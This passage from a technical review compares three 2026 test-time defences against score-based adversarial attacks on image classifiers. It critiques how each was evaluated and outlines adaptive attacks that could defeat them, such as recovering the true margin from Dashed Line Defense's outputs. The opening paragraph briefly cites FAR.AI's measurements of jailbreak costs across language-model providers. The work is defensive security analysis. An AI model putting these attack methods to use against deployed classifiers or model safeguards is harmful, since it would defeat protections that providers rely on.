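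A gap of more than a hundredfold under identical attacks is good evidence that some providers' layers make a difference, and it counts against the most pessimistic reading of Rando and colleagues. It doesn't address their point about the worst case, because the prices are for an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, so outsiders can study the method but can't rerun the whole test.

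## 2026: three new wrappers that each claim the lead

Three new test-time wrappers for image classifiers came out in 2026. Fu and colleagues proposed Dashed Line Defense in February, Dashtbani and colleagues published Random Logit Scaling in July, and Javeri and colleagues published Gradient Confusion Defense in October. All three change the scores but keep the top label, so they only protect against attackers who use the scores. Each group reports that its wrapper protects better than the earlier ones it tested, including AAA.

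### Dashed Line Defense: two broken lines

AAA failed because its reported margin follows one continuous curve within each interval, so an attacker who gets stuck can switch direction. Fu and colleagues replaced the curve with two broken lines. As in AAA, the defence divides the true margin L into intervals of length τ. With B as the lower end of the interval and d = L − B, it reports one of two values:

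- upper line: L′ = B + hτ + (1 − h)·d
- lower line: L′ = B + hτ − h·d

The choice depends on where L lies. Each interval consists of narrow stripes that belong alternately to the upper and the lower line. With the default values, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a stripe is 0.12 wide. The formulas then give, for example:

| True margin | Line | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | lower | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | upper | 5.23 |
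| 4.7 | lower | 0.39 |
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | upper | 4.53 |
| 1.9 | lower | 1.23 |

Suppose an attacker has an image with a true margin of 4.9 and finds a change that lowers it to 4.7. The reported margin falls from 5.23 to 0.39, so the attacker keeps the change. From there, lowering the true margin further within the interval raises the reported margin. An attacker who switches to maximising the reported margin can get the true margin from 4.7 to 4.0 and then to 3.9. But 3.9 is on the upper line, where the reported margin rises only if the true margin rises too, so the search goes backwards.

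Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the success of an ordinary attack, even one with unlimited queries. If the true margin starts at τ or above and no single step changes it by as much as s, the probability of success is at most

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋,

where p is the chance of landing on the upper line. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, the limit is 0.05% for s = 0.5 but 25% for s = 2, and for steps that can cross a whole interval it guarantees nothing. Square Attack's early changes can move the margin a long way, which probably explains why it still broke 27.7% of the images on a protected WideResNet-50.

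The proof covers a version that picks the line at random for each query. An attacker can defeat that version by resending an image until both values have appeared, which takes three queries on average when p = 0.5, though Fu and colleagues calculate five. They therefore recommend the version with fixed stripes.

### Random Logit Scaling: one multiplier for all scores

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a random number, which it draws afresh for each query:

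z′ = m·z,  m ~ U(a, b).

Because m is positive, the classes stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. If the top two logits differ by 3 and the other classes are negligible, the top class has a probability of 95%. With m = 0.5 the service reports 82%, and with m = 10 almost 100%. Dashtbani and colleagues mainly tested a narrow range of m, from 0.5 to 10, and a wide one, from 0.5 to 1,000.

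This badly hurts Square Attack because it stores the lowest margin observed so far, so one low draw can stall the search for a long time. Suppose the true margin is 3.0 and the service draws m = 0.5. The attacker sees 1.5 and stores it. If a later change lowers the true margin to 2.7, the attacker will notice the improvement only if the next m is below 0.556, which has about a 0.6% chance in the narrow range.

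NES, which has no such memory, estimates a new gradient from many queries at each step, so a single small multiplier does little damage. With the wide range, NES was the most successful of five attacks on all four models that Dashtbani and colleagues tested. On ResNet-18 it succeeded on 73.03% of the images, compared with 43.05% for Square Attack. Testing with Square Attack alone would have overestimated the defence's robustness on that model by about 30 percentage points.

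### Gradient Confusion Defense: scores chosen with the model's derivatives

Gradient Confusion Defense tries to return scores whose gradient points away from the true one. Let f be the difference between the top two probabilities, p_i − p_j, and f̃ the same difference in the returned scores p̃. The defence aims to minimise the inner product

⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩,  subject to Σ_k |p_k − p̃_k| ≤ ξ,

with ξ = 0.5. It does so in these steps:

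1. Compute J, the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, and v, the derivatives of f with respect to the logits.
2. Set the target direction t = −JᵀJ·v.
3. Search for probabilities p̃ within the limit ξ that maximise Σ_k t_k·s_k, where s_k = p̃_k·(1[k = i] − 1[k = j] − (p̃_i − p̃_j)) is the slope of f̃ with respect to logit k.
4. Rescale p̃ so that it adds up to 1.
5. If a different class has come out on top, swap its score with that of the original top class.

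The search is slow when there are many classes, so on ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores. The procedure uses no randomness, so averaging repeated answers does not help the attacker.

Step 3 depends on a doubtful approximation. The defence calculates a new p̃ for every image, so an attacker measures how p̃ changes from one image to the next. Javeri and colleagues instead assume that the altered logits change with the pixels exactly as the original logits do, because the two sets of scores are close. But two functions can be close in value and still have very different slopes, and the defence itself relies on this. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

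Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the exposed gradient and the true one. For ten ImageNet images, the average angles ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. For ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean stayed at about 25° to 28° during an attack. The defence aims to make the inner product of the two gradients negative, which requires an angle above 90°, so on average it failed. An attacker who follows a direction 50° off the true one still goes downhill, at about 64% of the full slope.

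Their theorem on gradient-estimating attacks shows a benefit only when the inner product is negative. Like the theorem of Qin and colleagues on random noise, it gives only an upper bound, where a defender needs a lower one. The theorem on random search does give a lower bound. The attacker misjudges a small step with a probability of at least θ/π, minus a correction, where θ is the angle between the gradients. An angle of 50° gives 28% before the correction. But the correction grows with the step size and the number of pixel values, so the theorem may guarantee nothing for Square Attack's large steps.

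### What each group tested

| | Dashed Line Defense | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient Confusion Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 models | none | ResNet-18, VGG-16, WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet models | WideResNet-50, RegNet-Y, MaxViT-T | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 |
| Images | 1,000, all classified correctly | 1,000 per dataset in most tests | 1,000 per dataset |
| ℓ∞ budget | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.05 |
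| ℓ2 budget | 10 | 1 on CIFAR-10, 5 on ImageNet | 1 on CIFAR-10, 5 on ImageNet |
| Query limit | 2,500 (ℓ2: 1,500) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | Square Attack | Square Attack, NES, Bandit, SignHunter, ZO-signSGD, BruSLe | Square Attack, Bandit, SignHunter, BruSLe |
| Rival defences | input noise, both versions of AAA | input, logit and feature noise, AAA-sine | input and logit noise, AAA-sine, Random Logit Scaling |
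| Adaptive tests | switching direction; accepting worse images | averaging 5 to 100 answers | averaging 10 answers; switching direction |
| Score distortion | not measured; the margin moves by at most 6 | average ℓ2 distance of 0.022 to 0.027 on CIFAR-10 | average ℓ1 distance of 0.58 on ImageNet |

(BruSLe limits the number of pixels that change, not the size of the change.)

The October paper neither tests nor cites Dashed Line Defense, although that defence had appeared eight months earlier with public code. Javeri and colleagues also list feature noise as a baseline but give no results for it, and they omit NES, the attack that had done best against Random Logit Scaling. The July paper doesn't include Dashed Line Defense either. None of the three groups compares its wrapper with an adversarially trained model, which a provider could use instead.

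Random Logit Scaling is the only one of the three wrappers that appears in another paper's comparison, and that comparison isn't independent because AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh of Sharif University of Technology is an author of both the July and October papers.

Javeri and colleagues conclude that their Gradient Confusion Defense achieves "state-of-the-art robustness". Their results support this on CIFAR-10, where five of the six attacks succeeded least often against it. Square Attack, for example, succeeded on 30.71% of the images, compared with 43.41% for AAA-sine and 47.31% for Random Logit Scaling. On ViT-B/16, however, AAA-sine did better against both ℓ∞ Square Attack (26.74% against 33.83%) and SignHunter (15.1% against 21.44%). AAA-sine also had the lowest success rate for ℓ∞ Square Attack on ResNet-50, at 47.06%.

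Random Logit Scaling has a similar problem with its settings. With the narrow range, Square Attack succeeded more often against it than against AAA-sine on all four models. On ResNet-18, for instance, the attack succeeded on 59.85% of images with Random Logit Scaling and 45.80% with AAA-sine. Random Logit Scaling beat AAA-sine only with the wide range. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 85.48% of the images on ResNet-18 even with the wide range.

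### Weak attacks in the adaptive tests

Fu and colleagues tried four versions of Square Attack on their defence. The table shows the accuracy that remained on WideResNet-50.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Switches direction after 23 failures | 5.9% | 71.9% |
| Accepts a worse image half of the time | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 60.9% |

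The defence does solve the problem it was built for. Switching direction, which had badly weakened both versions of AAA, hardly affected it.

Dashed Line Defense's worst-case accuracy, 60.9%, comes from simulated annealing, an attack that often accepts worse images early on and becomes stricter over time. The same attack left an undefended model with 58.1% accuracy, so the wrapper added only 2.8 points. For ℓ2 changes on MaxViT-T, accuracy was 81.5% with the wrapper and 81.6% without it.

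Simulated annealing is so weak because of its settings. It accepts a change that raises the margin by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% per step, so at first the attack accepts a change that raises the margin by 6, a whole interval, 79% of the time. T takes about 1,070 steps, or 43% of the query budget, to fall to 1. Square Attack uses its largest squares in this early phase, so the attack mostly wastes them.

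Fu and colleagues tuned these settings in the attacker's favour and call the result a "Nash equilibrium", a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. This holds at most for the four versions of the attack and the few defences they compared. The 60.9% figure is a good estimate of the defence's worst case only if a strong attack would do no better.

The formulas suggest one that would. In each interval, reported margins below B + hτ come only from the lower line, and those above it come only from the upper line. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which line a reported margin comes from. Fu and colleagues state that an attacker can't, although they list this separation among the defence's properties. With the default values, a reported margin of 0.30 is below 1.8, so it comes from the lower line, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. A reported margin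 of 5.23 comes from the upper line, and the true margin is (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9.

This attacker can convert every answer back and run Square Attack as if there were no defence, without extra queries. If the service returns probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio between the top two gives the reported margin. A provider could round the scores or keep τ and h secret, but τ and h are fixed numbers that an attacker could probably estimate from the answers to a series of slightly different images. Fu and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

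Random Logit Scaling has a comparable weakness. All the logits share the same multiplier, so it cancels out of any ratio of their differences:

(z′₁ − z′₂) / (z′₁ − z′₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

For logits of 8, 5 and 2, the ratio is 0.5 for any m, and it is zero exactly when the top two classes tie. AutoAttack has used a loss of this kind since 2020. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits and that the attacker knows about the defence, so their threat model allows the attack. If the service returns probabilities instead, large multipliers make most of them round to zero, and the attacker has to resend the image until m is small. With the wide range, m is below 10 about once in 105 queries.

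Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging instead. Against the wide range, Square Attack succeeded on 42.53% of the images with ten answers per image, about the same as without averaging, and on 75.73% with 25. Against the narrow range, plain NES already succeeded on 79.36%. The direction-switching attack succeeded on 81.42% against AAA-sine on this ResNet-18. If each defence faces its most successful attack, the advantage of Random Logit Scaling over AAA-sine therefore shrinks to 2–6 points, depending on the range.

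Javeri and colleagues used two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16 and compared the defences by the higher success rate:

| Defence | Averaging 10 answers | Switching direction | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

The supposed maximum for Gradient Confusion Defense is lower than the 33.83% that plain ℓ∞ Square Attack achieved on the same model. The paper doesn't state the norm for the adaptive attacks, but it is almost certainly ℓ∞. Against a defence without randomness, averaging only repeats the same answers and leaves fewer steps, so it should do no better than the plain attack. If the norm were ℓ2, averaging would have done better, with 24.04% success against 12.38% for plain Square Attack.

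An attacker can always use the plain attack, so the maximum should be at least 33.83%. The lead over Random Logit Scaling then falls from about 6 points to at most 2.4, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 images. The lead over AAA-sine falls from 10.4 points to at most 6.7.

Neither adaptive attack suited Gradient Confusion Defense well. Averaging counters randomness, which this defence doesn't have, and switching direction was designed to counter AAA. The limit of 1,000 queries also means that an attacker who averages ten answers per step gets only about 100 steps. A better test might use the 980 ImageNet scores that the defence only rescales, since their ratios stay correct, or start from an image prepared on a surrogate model.

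### Eleven queries per success

In the CIFAR-10 results for Gradient Confusion Defense, the average over successful attacks is misleading. The first two columns of figures come from Javeri and colleagues, and the others are calculated from them, assuming every failed attack used all 1,000 queries.

| Defence, ℓ∞ Square Attack | ASR | Average queries per success | Average over all images | All queries divided by successes |
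|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 112.46 | 118 | 119 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 80.52% | 178.96 | 339 | 421 |
| Random Logit Scaling | 47.31% | 90.88 | 570 | 1,205 |
| AAA-sine | 43.41% | 82.04 | 602 | 1,386 |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 30.71% | 11.10 | 696 | 2,267 |

Gradient Confusion Defense cuts the average number of queries per successful attack to about a tenth, but when the queries used in failed attacks are included, an attacker needs about 19 times as many per success as on the undefended model. The average of 11.10 indicates that most of the remaining successes came within the first few queries, when the attack relies mostly on its initial stripes and large squares. An attacker who can choose among images and gives up on each one after 50 queries would therefore need at most about 174 queries per success.

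On ViT-B/16, successful attacks against Gradient Confusion Defense took 257.21 queries on average, so the search was still making progress. The attack would probably have succeeded on more images if the limit had been 10,000 queries, as in the July paper.

### What remains of the scores

Gradient Confusion Defense changes the scores about twice as much as AAA does. On 1,000 ImageNet images, its average ℓ1 distance was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling with the narrow range. That average exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set, perhaps because they rescale the scores after the optimisation. Since a wrapper can usually protect more by distorting the scores more, a fair comparison would give every defence the same distortion.

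Fu and colleagues didn't measure distortion, but it must often be large. If only two classes matter, changing a true margin of 5.0 to 0.30 lowers the top class's probability from about 99% to 57%, an ℓ1 distance of 0.84. About half of MaxViT-T's predictions on ordinary ImageNet images fall on the lower line.

Random Logit Scaling's much better average ℓ2 distance, 0.027 for the wide range, is misleading. ResNet-18 is already almost certain about most CIFAR-10 images, so raising its confidence to 100% changes little. A model that always reports 100% has a calibration error equal to its error rate. The ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.47%, and the wide range raised its calibration error from 2.68% without a defence to 4.48%. The setting that beats AAA-sine therefore appears to return little more than the label, which a provider could do without a wrapper.

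Dashed Line Defense and Random Logit Scaling take almost no computing time. Javeri and colleagues put the extra time for their defence at about 15%. This is surprisingly low because the defence needs derivatives for each query, and calculating a gradient normally takes at least as long as the prediction.

### One baseline, very different results

All three groups tested input noise (ν = 0.01) and AAA-sine against Square Attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

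| Paper on | Model | Query limit | No defence | Input noise | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 53.6% | 47.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | RegNet-Y | 2,500 | 96.9% | 50.2% | 38.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | MaxViT-T | 2,500 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 29.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 85.89% | 57.20% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 99.47% | 83.49% | 47.06% |
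| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | 100% | 89.84% | 45.80% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 99.38% | 80.52% | 43.41% |

Against input noise, the attack succeeded 53.6% of the time on WideResNet-50 and 83.49% of the time on ResNet-50. The query limit can't explain the gap, because the WideResNet-50 test allowed more queries, and more queries help the attacker. In a separate test by Dashtbani and colleagues, the success rate against the same noise rose from 76.10% at 1,000 queries to 86.39% at 10,000.

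The choice of model may explain part of the gap. Among the three networks that Fu and colleagues tested, the success rate against input noise varied by 25 points. But WideResNet-50 and ResNet-50 are closely related, and the attack did about equally well on both without a defence and against AAA-sine (47.6% and 47.06%), although the groups used slightly different settings for AAA. The two sets of results differ substantially only when the defence is random.

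This points to how each group counts a success against a random model. An attack could count as successful at the first wrong answer, even an accidental one, or only if the final image also fools the model on a re-test. Fu and colleagues report the model's accuracy on the attacked images, which would fit a re-test, while Javeri and colleagues report the share of images attacked successfully within the limit. The descriptions in the papers don't settle which rule each group used. All three groups have published their code, so someone could find out by running one group's attack on another group's model.

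Until then, AAA-sine is a better baseline than input noise for comparing these papers, because its results agree more closely across them. It also allows a rough comparison of Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense, which were never tested against each other. Under plain Square Attack, Dashed Line Defense clearly beat AAA-sine on all three ImageNet models. On MaxViT-T, for example, the attack broke 9.0% of images with Dashed Line Defense and 29.5% with AAA-sine. Gradient Confusion Defense lost to AAA-sine on both of its ImageNet models, although the attacker had fewer queries. Dashed Line Defense is therefore probably the stronger of the two on ImageNet against an attacker who doesn't know which defence is running. The order could reverse against an attacker who does know, because they can work out the true margin from Dashed Line Defense's answers, whereas Gradient Confusion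 Defense's changes depend on derivatives that only the provider can calculate.
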